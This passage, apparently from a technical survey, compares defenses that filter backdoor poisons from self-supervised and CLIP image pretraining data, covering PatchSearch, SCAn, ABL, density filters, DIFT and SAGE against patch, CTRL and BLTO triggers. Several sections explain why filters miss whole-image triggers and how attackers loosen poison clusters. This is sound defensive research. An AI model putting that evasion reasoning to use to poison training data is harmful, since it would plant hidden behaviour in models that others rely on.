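Qian and colleagues reran PatchSearch as a baseline and got much worse results than its designers, Tejankar and colleagues. With Rottweiler as the target class and 0.5% poisoning, Qian and colleagues report that real triggers made up only 10% of PatchSearch's top 20 windows and 3% of its top 100, compared with 95% and 96% for PoisonCAM. Tejankar and colleagues report 100% in PatchSearch's top 20 for the same class, network, pretraining method and poisoning rate.

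The table gives averages over ten target classes for ViT-B with MoCo-v3.

| Poisoning rate | Filter and who ran it | Images removed | TPR | Precision | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 1,567 | 98.8% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, Qian and colleagues | 12,808 | 84.4% | 5.4% | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5% | PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues | 1,571 | 98.7% | 49.3% | 38.8% | 0.7% |
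| 1% | PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 2,368 | 99.0% | 59.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | PatchSearch, Qian and colleagues | 10,741 | 99.0% | 20.9% | 50.4% | 2.0% |
| 1% | PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues | 2,215 | 99.1% | 64.3% | 50.4% | 1.1% |

At 0.5% poisoning, PoisonCAM's results are almost identical to those PatchSearch's designers reported for their own filter, and at 1% they are slightly better. The case that PoisonCAM is a large improvement therefore depends on the rerun of PatchSearch being more accurate than the original figures.

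The two teams used very similar setups, with ImageNet-100, ten target classes, 50×50 patches and the same two poisoning rates. Qian and colleagues ran the official PatchSearch code, and the settings they list for PoisonCAM, such as 1,000 clusters and two images per cluster, match the PatchSearch defaults. But they trained their own encoders because PatchSearch's designers had not released theirs.

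A weak attack doesn't explain this result, despite what happened with MoCo-v2. With Rottweiler as the target, the ASR before filtering was 63.9% in the rerun and about 29% in the designers' own experiments, so the rerun should have been the easier case.

The teams may have counted success differently. Tejankar and colleagues count how many of the top 20 images are poisons. Qian and colleagues count retrieved trigger patches, and in a related test they counted a window as correct if it contained any part of the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues would therefore count a window cut from the wrong part of a poisoned image as a success, while Qian and colleagues would not. This could explain some of the gap between their top-20 results, but precision means the same thing in both papers, and it fell from 48.3% to 5.4%.

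The results also depend partly on chance, because the search scores only a small sample of images. When the designers varied the size of this sample with ambulance as the target class, the share of poisons in the top 20 ranged from 0% to 100%, and the default settings gave 80%. Chance could explain a poor result for one class, but it is unlikely to explain a ninefold drop in precision averaged over ten classes.

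That leaves the Grad-CAM step, which PoisonCAM replaced. In Qian and colleagues' examples, the Grad-CAM heatmaps were scattered and often missed the patch. Their encoders, or how the code read them, may have made Grad-CAM unreliable. If so, PatchSearch can fail even on the visible patches it was built for, with no obvious warning to the defender. But the team that reran PatchSearch has a competing filter, so a third group would have to repeat the test to settle the matter.

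In the rerun, laptop and pirate ship kept ASRs of 24.5% and 15.1% after filtering, while the other eight classes were at 3.5% or below. The Rottweiler backdoor nearly disappeared, with an ASR of 0.4%, even though only two of the top 20 windows showed a real trigger. A few windows with real triggers may be enough for the final classifier to find the poisons. However, the rerun also discarded an average of about 12,000 clean images, nearly a tenth of the training set, and accuracy on clean images fell from 69.3% to 66.9%.

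### The same steps on a whole-image trigger

With a whole-image trigger, the filters would run as usual and list suspect images. The argument that follows is based on the filters' design, not on measurements.

Clustering does not depend on a patch, so it could still help. If the poisons fill a cluster of their own, the search will draw some of them. If they are mixed in with clean images of the target class, as Li and colleagues found for contrastive backdoors, it may not. When a share q of a cluster is poisoned, the chance that two random images include at least one poison is 1 − (1 − q)², which is 75% when half the cluster is poisoned and 19% when a tenth is. For CTRL, however, *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the poisons sit unusually close to one another, and it builds a density-based filter on that observation.

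PatchSearch's first difficulty with a periodic pattern such as CTRL's is locating the trigger. Grad-CAM can show which part of an image matters most, but the pattern is equally present everywhere. Any heat it produces should be spread fairly evenly, so the hottest window will depend on the rest of the picture, perhaps a dog's head. PatchSearch always cuts out some window, whether or not it contains anything unusual.

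The 60×60 window covers about 7% of a 224×224 image. It holds a 50×50 patch completely, and the patch fills more than two thirds of it. From a CTRL poison, the same window takes a fragment of the pattern along with a piece of dog. Suppose the attacker raised the strength F(u,v) of one wave by Δ. The wave has height G at each pixel, and the squares of these heights add up to 1 over the image. Pasting a window W of the pattern onto a clean image then raises that image's F(u,v) by only

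$$\Delta \sum_{(i,j)\in W} G(i,j,u,v)^2 \;\approx\; \Delta \cdot \frac{60^2}{224^2} \;\approx\; 0.07\,\Delta$$

The rest of the fragment's energy spreads over neighboring frequencies.

A visible patch moves the embedding even though it covers only 5% of the image, because patches appeared during pretraining as small objects inside larger views, as they do when pasted. A crop of a CTRL poison has the pattern from edge to edge, so pretraining never required the encoder to respond to a fragment surrounded by clean pixels. CTRL's success also depends heavily on the strength of the trigger, so a fragment at 7% of the original strength probably does little.

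A larger window would not solve this, because pasting copies the image's content together with the trigger. At 200×200 pixels the window replaces 80% of the test image, so nearly every test image would move to the new cluster whether the source was poisoned or clean. A window of the right size can carry a patch and little else, but no window size can do this for a pattern spread evenly over the image.

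PoisonCAM has the opposite problem. Masking 7% of the pixels leaves 93% of the pattern in place, and every mask removes about the same amount of the pattern wherever it lands. The distances between the masked copies and the cluster center would then differ mainly because the masks hide different parts of the dog. The formula for a stretches these differences, however small, to fill the range from 0 to 1, so the map would have a clear peak even if the trigger contributed nothing to it.

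If poisons score no higher than clean images, the scores can't help decide which clusters to prune. At 1% poisoning, 20 images picked at random have about a one-in-five chance of including a poison, so the top 20 would consist mostly or entirely of clean images with influential parts.

The final classifier would learn to recognize those parts. Even if a few of the windows came from poisons, the classifier would have trouble learning the pattern from them. Shrinking a window from 60 to 20 pixels triples the pattern's frequency, so the classifier would see a different pattern each time. The classifier's augmentations, taken from MoCo-v2, also randomly convert images to grayscale, which removes most of a trigger hidden in the color channels. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against Backdoor Attacks On SSL* (Satpathy, Nilaksh and Rajwade, 2024) reports that CTRL's attack success rate fell from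 83.6% to 10.4%, about chance level, when a backdoored SimCLR encoder was given only the brightness of each CIFAR-10 image.

The classifier would also be trained on mislabeled images. The real poisons are among its negative examples and carry the full pattern, so it would learn to treat the pattern as harmless. The designers reduce this problem by leaving out the highest-scoring images, but that helps only if the poisons score high.

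BLTO is harder to predict. Its trigger seems to move images toward the target class even in clean encoders, so a window from a BLTO poison might have somewhat more influence than the same window from the clean original. The poisons would still have to outrank clean images from every other class, some of which also have influential parts, and it is unclear whether changing each pixel by at most 3% would be enough to do that.

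A defender might not notice that PatchSearch had failed. Suppose it discarded 5% of the images, as it does with a clean dataset, but in effect picked them at random from a set of 127,000 images that included 1,270 poisons. It would remove about 64 poisons, and the poisoning rate would stay at 1%. The top 20 windows offer some warning. In a patch attack, the same colored square appears again and again, while a mixture of dog heads and car wheels means that the filter has not found a patch. Such a mixture does not prove that the data are clean. Looking more closely at the windows would not help, because the example trigger in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* stayed invisible when magnified 20 times.

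Transplanting a suspicious feature and watching the clusters could in principle work without a patch. Satpathy and colleagues found that the difference between a CTRL poison and its original is nearly the same for every image. A filter that isolated this difference could add it to the test images at full strength and leave their content intact. But the filter would have to isolate the difference without the originals, and a shared pattern would match BLTO poorly because BLTO's changes depend on the image.

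### No direct test, and little indirect evidence

Apparently no one has published a test of PatchSearch or PoisonCAM on CTRL, BLTO or a similar whole-image trigger. Qian and colleagues describe CTRL but tested only patches, which they consider feasible and destructive enough to justify that focus. Sun and colleagues do not mention PatchSearch in their review of defenses. Satpathy and colleagues cite it, but their main results on CTRL cover only their own two defenses, blur during training and brightness-only images at test time. Zhu and colleagues tested their filter on CTRL and compared it with two density-based baselines.

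Other authors state the limitation without testing it. Gupta and Passerone list PatchSearch as limited to visible patches and unsuited to subtle perturbations. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* warns that detectors tuned to compact patches "can fail catastrophically" on frequency-domain and image-specific triggers. This warning is about patch detectors in general, many of which inspect supervised models or incoming images instead of training sets.

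The closest experiments tested only Grad-CAM. *IPBA* (2025) presents an imperceptible attack on federated learning, where several parties train a shared encoder without pooling their data. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps looked very similar across the models compared, so no hot spot revealed the attack. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) also reports that Grad-CAM failed against its whole-image trigger. Both results fit the argument that Grad-CAM has nothing to locate, but they are weak evidence. The attackers ran the tests themselves, and in the 2024 attack they also trained the backdoored encoder, with an objective that kept its behavior on clean images close to normal. An attacker who can only add poisoned images to a dataset cannot control training this way.

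Testing PatchSearch directly on CTRL would not be difficult. The test would need a setting where CTRL works, which rules out full-size ImageNet-100 images, on which Dai and colleagues found it near chance. Zhu and colleagues measured ASRs of 49% to 67% for CTRL on ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-10. PatchSearch also works on images as small as those in CIFAR-10. With an 8×8 patch at that size, Tejankar and colleagues removed every poison just by discarding the highest-scoring tenth of clusters, so image size would not explain a failure on CTRL.

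Researchers could also test the pasting step by itself because, unlike defenders, they have the clean original of every poison. They could paste the same window from each poison and its original onto the same test images and compare how many of those images change cluster. The difference would be the effect of the trigger fragment alone. Repeating the comparison with larger windows would show whether any window size separates poisons from clean images.

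## Embedding screens compared on supervised and contrastive backdoors

Some filters examine only the embeddings that a network trained on the suspect data gives to its training images. Because they do not rely on a window or a patch, a whole-image trigger should in principle be no harder for them to detect than a pasted square. Their success depends on where the poisons' embeddings lie relative to those of clean images. Most of these filters come from supervised learning, where poisons tend to form their own cluster. Li and colleagues tested the filters with the same trigger, changing only the learning method.

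### One trigger, two ways of learning

Li and colleagues altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 1%, all from one target class. In some runs they pasted a 5×5 patch at a random position, and in others they added CTRL's frequency trigger. They trained a ResNet-18 either for 20 epochs with the correct labels or for 500 epochs with a contrastive method and no labels, choosing these lengths so that both reached similar accuracy on clean images.

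With SimCLR, the frequency trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.3%, so a screen that misses these poisons lets through a working backdoor. The patch trigger was weaker, with an ASR of 33.2% in one of the paper's tables and 57.0% in another.

To measure how far the poisons mix with clean images, the team defined an entanglement ratio. They built a pool of 800 images from each class plus 800 poisons, which they treated as an extra class. They then took 1,000 other clean images of the target class and found the k nearest neighbors of each in the pool. For any group c, the ratio is the average share of those neighbors that belong to c:

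$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbors of } x \text{ in group } c}{k}\right]$$

If the neighbors of clean target-class images came from the pool at random, poisons would make up 9% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. After supervised training, poisons were about as common among these neighbors as images of an unrelated class, but after contrastive training they were much more common. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisons made up around 31% of the neighbors, about the same share as clean target-class images.

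The same difference appeared with the patch trigger and with three other network architectures. Reading the embeddings from an earlier layer does not help either, because the poisons were entangled at each depth measured. In classifiers trained on a backdoored SimCLR encoder cut off at different layers, accuracy and ASR rose together with depth, from 64.5% and 15.2% at an early layer to 83.1% and 86.4% at the last one.

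*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* uses "entanglement ratio" for a different quantity. The researchers add the trigger to test images from all classes and count how many of these images' nearest neighbors come from the target class. This measures whether the backdoor works on new images, while the ratio of Li and colleagues describes the mixture that a training-set filter has to separate.

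### Screens that look for a separate group

Activation clustering splits each class's embeddings into two clusters and computes a silhouette score, which is high when images lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. The class with the highest score is the suspected target, and the smaller of its two clusters is the suspected set of poisons. The method needs class labels, which self-supervised data lack, so Li and colleagues supplied them. Even then it failed on the contrastive frequency poisons, because the target class scored lower than some clean classes. They do not show the matching result for supervised training, so this test has no control.

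SCAn, the statistical contamination analyzer, treats each embedding as the sum of an identity shared by all images of a class and a variation specific to each image. It estimates the normal variation from a small clean set, then looks for a class that fits better as a mixture of two identities than as one. The test used 1,000 clean images for the estimate and ran SCAn on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. The table gives the share of triggered images SCAn caught at three false positive rates (FPR). The last column comes from the CTRL paper.

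| FPR | Contrastive, frequency | Supervised, frequency | Contrastive, patch | Supervised, patch | Supervised, patch (CTRL paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.0% | 63.0% | 28.4% | 51.5% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 28.0% | 66.5% | 63.3% | 71.8% | 97.0% |
| 2% | 28.0% | 68.0% | 76.7% | 85.5% | 97.0% |

Under contrastive learning, SCAn detects the two triggers about equally well at the strictest setting. Allowing more false positives raises the detection of patches to 76.7% but leaves the frequency trigger at 28.0%. At an FPR of 2%, switching from supervised to contrastive learning lowers SCAn's detection rate by about 9 points on patches and 40 points on the frequency trigger. Attack strength does not explain this gap, since the patch attack was weaker and should have left fewer traces. The CTRL paper suggests that a mixture of two groups fits frequency poisons poorly, so SCAn labels many of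 them clean even when it picks the right class.

These rates may not carry over exactly to a training set. The test used ten times as many triggered images as the training set had poisons, so most of them were probably made for the test. They also made up half of the images examined, compared with 1% of the training set. If SCAn caught 28% of the 500 training poisons, about 360 would remain, or 0.7% of the data. In the CTRL paper, the attack still reached an ASR close to 50% at 0.5% poisoning, so the backdoor would survive.

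For supervised patch backdoors, the CTRL paper reports that SCAn caught 97.0% of triggered images at every setting, while Li and colleagues report 51.5% to 85.5%. Both describe a 5×5 patch, and their figures for the frequency trigger are identical. Labeling is one possible reason for the difference. Li and colleagues kept the labels of their poisons correct, but the CTRL paper does not specify whether its patch poisons had correct labels. Labeling had a large effect when Li and colleagues ran STRIP, a detector that checks whether predictions stay stable when other images are overlaid. It caught 59.8% of supervised patch inputs with wrong labels and 5.9% with correct ones. The 97.0% figure makes the gap between patches and the frequency trigger look much larger than it does in Li and colleagues' study.

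Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses the training loss instead of the embeddings to find poisons. In supervised training, a network learns a simple trigger faster than it learns what objects look like, so the loss on poisons falls first, and ABL isolates the images with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues found that under contrastive training the loss on poisons and clean images falls at a similar pace, and that ABL caught far fewer poisons.

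| Share of images isolated | Contrastive, frequency | Supervised, frequency | Contrastive, patch | Supervised, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 93.6% |
| 5% | 39.6% | 99.4% | 24.3% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% | 99.8% |

In contrastive training, ABL caught more frequency poisons than patch poisons, the reverse of SCAn's ordering. This may be because the patch attack was weaker. Whether a whole-image trigger is harder to find than a patch therefore depends on the screen, even with the same learner.

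ABL's contrastive results are also better than they first appear. The 500 images with the lowest loss included only 12 frequency poisons, but the next 2,000 included about 186, roughly nine times what chance would give. Li and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the low poisoning rate. The low rate cannot fully explain it, because isolating 5% of the images at random would catch only 5% of the poisons. The loss is somewhat informative about the frequency trigger, but not enough to serve as a filter, since isolating a fifth of the data would still leave 182 poisons.

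### Mixed in, yet packed together

The same study found that the embeddings of triggered images were much closer to each other than those of clean images from one class, even though the triggered images mixed with the target class. A filter can use this difference. Li and colleagues computed the average pairwise distance between embeddings within each CIFAR-10 class and within a group of triggered images, and scaled the results so that the smallest value was 0. The triggered images had the value 0, and every clean class had at least 0.56.

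Their explanation is that the encoder learns two things from a poison. What the picture shows ties it to the target class, and the trigger ties it to the other poisons. The simplified model from the CTRL paper, in which a poison's embedding is a mixture of its clean image and the trigger, makes this more concrete. Suppose clean target-class embeddings scatter around a center with an average squared distance σ² from it, the trigger's embedding lies at a distance δ from that center, and the trigger has weight α in the mixture. The average squared distances are then

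$$\begin{aligned}
\text{clean to clean:}\quad & 2\sigma^2 \\
\text{poison to poison:}\quad & 2(1-\alpha)^2\sigma^2 \\
\text{poison to clean:}\quad & \left(1+(1-\alpha)^2\right)\sigma^2 + \alpha^2\delta^2
\end{aligned}$$

Every poison has the same trigger, so the trigger cancels out of the distance between two poisons, leaving only a shrunken version of their differences. With α = 0.5 and δ = σ, the squared distance is 2σ² between two clean images of the same class, 1.5σ² between a clean image and a poison, and 0.5σ² between two poisons. A clean image is then closer to a typical poison than to a typical clean image of its own class, which produces entanglement, while the poisons are closest to one another, which produces density. At δ = 1.73σ, a clean image is equally far from poisons and from other clean images of its class, which is roughly the situation with MoCo on CIFAR-100.

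The model also suggests why the earlier screens fail. Activation clustering and SCAn look for a group whose center is displaced from the rest of its class, but in the model the center of the poisons moves by only αδ, or half of σ in the example. The main difference is that the poisons are less spread out.

An attacker could try to loosen the group by weakening the trigger, which lowers α, but this also weakens the tie between poisons. Li and colleagues varied the strength of the frequency trigger and found that the contrastive ASR rose toward 100% and then fell sharply, with the entanglement ratio following a similar curve. As the strength rose, the poisons' embeddings kept less and less information about the underlying pictures. In supervised training, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there. A contrastive backdoor therefore seems to need poisons that keep some of their original content.

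### Filtering by density

Li and colleagues turned this into a filter that trains an encoder on the suspect data, clusters all the embeddings by density and removes the densest clusters. They mostly used DBSCAN, which forms a cluster wherever at least N_min images lie within a distance ε of one another. They set ε to 0.3 by plotting each image's average distance to its nearest neighbors in sorted order and taking the distance where the curve bends most. The table converts their true positive rates (TPR) and FPRs for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 into counts.

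| Poisons in the data | N_min | TPR | FPR | Poisons left | Clean images removed | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 5,049 | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 500 (1%) | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | about 100 | 198 | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 4,655 | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 190 | 59.8% | 78.1% |

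At 1% poisoning, the looser setting nearly eliminates the backdoor, bringing ASR close to the 10% expected by chance. However, only 9% of the images it removes are poisons, and it discards about as many clean images as a whole CIFAR-10 class contains. The discarded clean images probably came from several classes, since accuracy fell by only about two points from the unfiltered encoder's 82.1%. With the stricter setting, 67% of the removed images are poisons and accuracy barely falls, but the 100 or so poisons left in the training set are enough for an ASR of 43.8%.

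The number of poisons left after filtering does not fully predict the attack success rate. At 5% poisoning, 55 leftover poisons gave a higher success rate than 100 did at 1%. The poisons that escape the filter may be unusually effective. The paper does not report variation across repeated runs, so the difference may also be chance.

A defender can also follow a weak filter with another defense. In the encoder with an ASR of 43.8%, the team pruned the channels most sensitive to small changes in their input. This pruning requires no data, and it reduced the ASR to 12.6% and accuracy to 79.6%.

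OPTICS, a related algorithm, orders the images by how densely packed their surroundings are, so it does not depend on one fixed ε. At 1% poisoning it reached a TPR of 99.6% and an FPR of 0%, which would leave 2 of the 500 poisons and remove essentially no clean images. It took about 1.5 hours, compared with 10 seconds for DBSCAN. Li and colleagues do not report an ASR after retraining for OPTICS, but with so few poisons left the backdoor would probably fail.

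These are the best results any embedding screen in the study achieved on an invisible trigger, but they cover only one pretraining method and one small dataset, with a strong attack. A defender also would not know which DBSCAN setting to choose, because telling the good setting from the bad one requires measuring ASR, which only someone with the trigger can do.

Zhu and colleagues criticize the density filter for this trade-off between missed poisons and running time, and their DIFT method tries to avoid it. After each training epoch, DIFT uses a fast approximate search to find every image's distance to its kth nearest neighbor and picks the images with the smallest distances. Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so DIFT compares each candidate with ten trusted clean images per class, called anchors. A clean candidate should be near the anchors of some class, so DIFT lists those far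 from all anchors as suspects. It repeats this until the list stops changing, then spreads the suspect label to similar images to catch the remaining poisons. Finally, it adjusts the encoder to push the suspects apart and continues training on the rest instead of retraining from scratch.

The anchor step is hard to reconcile with full entanglement, because poisons in the middle of the target class would be close to its anchors. Both findings can hold if the poisons form a tight group off to one side of the class, near enough to be neighbors of many clean images but farther from the average anchor than a clean image in a dense region is. The stage of training may also matter, since Zhu and colleagues show their detections at around epochs 100 to 140, while Li and colleagues trained for 500 epochs. The anchors also reintroduce the need for labels. Ten images per class are easy to supply for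 CIFAR-10, but an unlabeled web collection has no list of classes to draw them from.

### Image-text pretraining, where poisons look sparse

By contrast, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisons have sparser surroundings than clean images in pretraining with CLIP, a contrastive method that matches each image with its caption. They used the 2.3 million images still available from CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. A filter that removes the densest images, as the CIFAR-10 filters do, would have kept these poisons and raised their share of the data.

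Their filter takes random batches of 2,048 image-text pairs and measures how isolated each image is within its batch. The simplest score is d_k, the distance to the kth nearest neighbor, with k = 16. Another, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), divides this distance by the same distance for each neighbor o and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

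N_k(q) is the set of the k nearest neighbors of image q. A value well above 1 means q is more isolated than its neighbors. A third score, DAO, also corrects for how many dimensions the data locally occupy.

Much of the difference from CIFAR-10 comes from how rare the poisons are. At 0.01% poisoning, a batch of 2,048 contains an average of 0.2 poisons, so a poison's sixteenth nearest neighbor is a clean image. That neighbor is far away if the encoder places triggered images in a region of their own. At 5% poisoning, a batch contains about 100 poisons, enough to supply all 16 of a poison's nearest neighbors. But poisons can still look sparse, because each has only about 100 poisons nearby to draw neighbors from, while a clean image has more than 1,900 clean images.

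The results for the patch trigger fit this account. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random poison scores higher than a random clean image, stayed at or near 100% for all three scores up to 5% poisoning. At 10%, SLOF fell to 63%, close to the 50% of random guessing, and recovered to nearly 100% when the team raised k to 256. Whether poisons look dense or sparse therefore depends on the poisoning rate, the number of images searched and k. Defenders know the last two but not the poisoning rate, so they should check both ends of the density ranking.

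Whether CTRL poisons on CIFAR-10 look dense or sparse could also depend on how many images are searched. The 500 poisons form a dense group in a search of all 50,000 images. A random batch of 2,048 would contain only about 20 of them, so a poison's sixteenth-nearest neighbor would be one of the more distant poisons. Comparing the two searches would show whether the two findings conflict or only reflect different ways of searching, but no one seems to have done so.

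The study also compared patches with whole-image triggers. Periodic stripes and a faint superimposed picture cover the whole image, as BLTO's trigger does. The table uses the simple distance score. Its last two columns give the FPR at the cutoff that catches 95% of the poisons, and "n/r" marks values the paper does not report.

| Trigger | ASR, ResNet-50 | AUC, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT-B | AUC, ViT-B | FPR, ResNet-50 | FPR, ViT-B |
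|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.75% | 99.8% | 98.48% | 0.32% | 6.23% |
| Periodic stripes | 67.3% | 99.67% | 82.9% | 99.33% | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Superimposed picture | 75.9% | 99.82% | 95.8% | 99.68% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| Optimized (BLTO) | 98.3% | 99.85% | 13.2% | 91.24% | n/r | n/r |
| Patch, original captions | 95.0% | 96.75% | 19.0% | 69.22% | 12.75% | 84.17% |

Whole-image triggers were no harder to find than the patch. Leaving the captions unchanged did make detection harder. Most attacks gave each poison a caption naming the target, such as "a photo of a banana", whatever the picture showed. The attack in the last row put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, and the FPR on ResNet-50 rose from 0.32% to 12.75%. Backdoors in image-only pretraining resemble this case, because their poisons also show the target class.

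Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained with ResNet-50. The ASR fell to 0.0% for the patch, 0.2% for the stripes and 0.6% for the superimposed picture. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, partly because the filter also removed useless images, such as placeholders for photos that were no longer available. Huang and colleagues did not report this test for BLTO.

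ABL did poorly here too, with AUCs from 28% to 64% on ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues suggest that an image's contrastive loss is a noisy signal because it depends on which other images are in the same batch. This may also partly explain why ABL failed on CIFAR-10.

### Cleaning from a few verified poisons

A different approach uses examples that someone has already confirmed as poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from 22 verified images on CIFAR-10, of which 2 are poisons and 20 are clean, two from each class. They train a feature extractor on a separate clean dataset, CIFAR-100, in such a way that similar images get similar embeddings. The filter then scores each image i by comparing it with the verified set G:

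$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

s_ij is the cosine similarity between images i and j, τ is a scale learned during training, and g_j is 1 if image j is a verified poison and 0 if it is clean. The score is the weighted share of poisons among the verified images, and the filter removes an image when its score reaches 0.5. The method fits no parameters to the 22 images, so it cannot overfit them.

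Han and colleagues tested only supervised models and correctly labeled poisons. Against attacks that aim to misclassify a single chosen test image, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average while removing 769 to 995 images in total. It was weaker against backdoors, where the attack success rate fell from 91% to 13% for Narcissus, an optimized whole-image trigger, from 90% to 27% for a patch, from 94% to 34% for periodic stripes, and from 94% to 46% for a superimposed picture. For the last three, the attackers had also chosen to poison the images that would make the attack strongest.

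Activation clustering, run for comparison, cut Narcissus's attack success rate to 4% but left the other three attacks at 89% or higher. These victim models were all trained with labels, so contrastive learning is not the only reason this screen fails.

SAGE's extractor never trains on the suspect data, so applying SAGE to self-supervised pretraining would spare the defender a pretraining run in which the encoder learns the backdoor. But it would also lose the signal that density filters use, because poisons become dense only once an encoder has learned the trigger. To a clean extractor, a CTRL poison may look almost the same as its original. BLTO might be easier to find this way if its trigger moves images toward the target class even in clean encoders, as Chen and colleagues found.

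Finding verified poisons is the other difficulty. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that alter an image subtly and keep its label. A defender would need to find at least two such images before running the filter. The clean examples also need to cover all classes. When the team drew them at random instead, the filter removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. A defender with unlabeled images can't balance the examples by class, but could draw them from clusters of embeddings instead.

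### Cost and base rates on larger collections

The published running times cover very different amounts of data, so how they grow with dataset size matters more than the times themselves. For 50,000 images, DBSCAN took 10 seconds, SAGE takes 4 minutes, and OPTICS took 1.5 hours. Computing the batch-based scores of Huang and colleagues took about 15 minutes on four GPUs for 2.3 million pairs.

A batch method compares each image with a fixed number of others, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of images. For the 142 million images used to train DINOv2, the batch scores would take about 15 hours on the same four GPUs, and SAGE would take about eight days on one. If DBSCAN and OPTICS compare every pair of images, their running time grows with the square of the number of images, and DBSCAN would take about two and a half years on this collection and OPTICS more than a thousand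 years. Approximate neighbor search, which Zhu and colleagues use, avoids most of these comparisons.

Scoring takes a small part of the total compute. Huang and colleagues estimate that pretraining one model on CC3M takes about 100 GPU-hours, while scoring the data takes about one. SAGE avoids the first of the usual two pretraining runs. DIFT avoids the second, but it modifies an encoder that has learned the trigger.

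High precision is also harder to achieve in large collections because attackers can work at much lower poisoning rates. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work on buying expired web domains, put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at about $10 for 0.01% of the data and about $10,000 for 0.1%. At 0.01%, even the strict DBSCAN setting, with its TPR of 80.1% and FPR of 0.4%, would have a precision of 2% instead of 67%. In a collection of 142 million images, it would discard about 570,000 clean images to remove some 11,400 of 14,200 poisons. A developer could easily accept losing 0.4% of the data, but no one could inspect the flagged images one by one.

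In CLIP, where poisoned captions help the attacker, poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough for an attack success rate of 100%. But such low poisoning rates may not work in image-only pretraining, where CTRL was already much weaker at 0.1%.

The search method also determines whether a filter can detect rare poisons as a group. With N_min = 30, DBSCAN cannot form a cluster from fewer than 30 images (0.06% of CIFAR-10). The 14,200 poisons in the larger collection would be enough to form a dense cluster if the search covers the whole collection, but so would the copies of any popular picture that appears on many websites. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical images of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption.

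Those duplicate cake images acted as a backdoor that nobody had planted, although an evaluation would count them as false positives. The team reconstructed a trigger pattern from a model trained on the data, and the pattern made the model match 92% of test images with the cake caption. The same procedure reached only 45% and 13% in two attempts with "great white shark", which had no such duplicates.

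### Density filters and optimized triggers

Huang and colleagues ran a density-based detector on BLTO. On ResNet-50, where the attack worked, it ranked the poisons almost perfectly. This is direct evidence about image-text pretraining but is less informative about image-only pretraining, because the altered captions gave the model a strong signal linking the poisons. The weaker results on ViT-B are also poor evidence about evasion, because the attack barely worked there and the model's accuracy on clean images was only 6.4%.

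No published study appears to have tested a density filter on BLTO in image-only pretraining. Li and colleagues used a trigger from a generator network only in their supervised experiments, and Zhu and colleagues do not mention BLTO in their review of poisoning attacks. ASSET missed BLTO's poisons when tested, but it does not rank images by density, so that result does not show whether a density filter would also miss them.

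The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who found that images with a trigger lie close together regardless of class, even when the attack success rate is low. But on SimCLR encoders trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, BLTO's trigger raised the similarity of unrelated images less than half as much as CTRL's did. BLTO's poisons may therefore form a looser group, although these measurements used triggered test images, not the poisons themselves.

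BLTO's trigger also differs from image to image, so it would not cancel out of the distance between two poisons as CTRL's does. Suppose its effect on the embedding varies around an average with a mean squared size of s². In the simplified model, the squared distance between two poisons then becomes

$$2(1-\alpha)^2\sigma^2 + 2\alpha^2 s^2$$

At α = 0.5, the poisons are still packed more tightly than clean images unless s is larger than 1.73σ, which would require the trigger to scatter them far more widely than the target class is spread. BLTO trains its generator to do the opposite, bringing triggered images close to the target class. A density filter therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting BLTO's poisons, but this prediction rests on a simple model, and the FPR may still be too high. With the original captions in CLIP, detection with an AUC of nearly 97% still required flagging about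 one clean image in eight to catch 95% of the poisons.

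## Filters tested by their designers and by attackers

ASSET's designers reported that it caught nearly all of CTRL's poisons. When BLTO's designers later ran ASSET on their own poisons, it missed nearly all of them. INACTIVE's designers similarly reported that their attack gets past ASSET.

| Who ran ASSET | Whole-image trigger | Settings | TPR | FPR | Retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
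| Its designers (Pan and colleagues) | CTRL | four pretraining methods, two datasets | 91–99% | 0.1–0.7% | yes |
| BLTO's designers (Sun and colleagues) | BLTO | CIFAR-10 only | 5.4% | 32.2% | no |
| INACTIVE's designers | INACTIVE | CIFAR-10 only | 7.1% | 1.8% | no |

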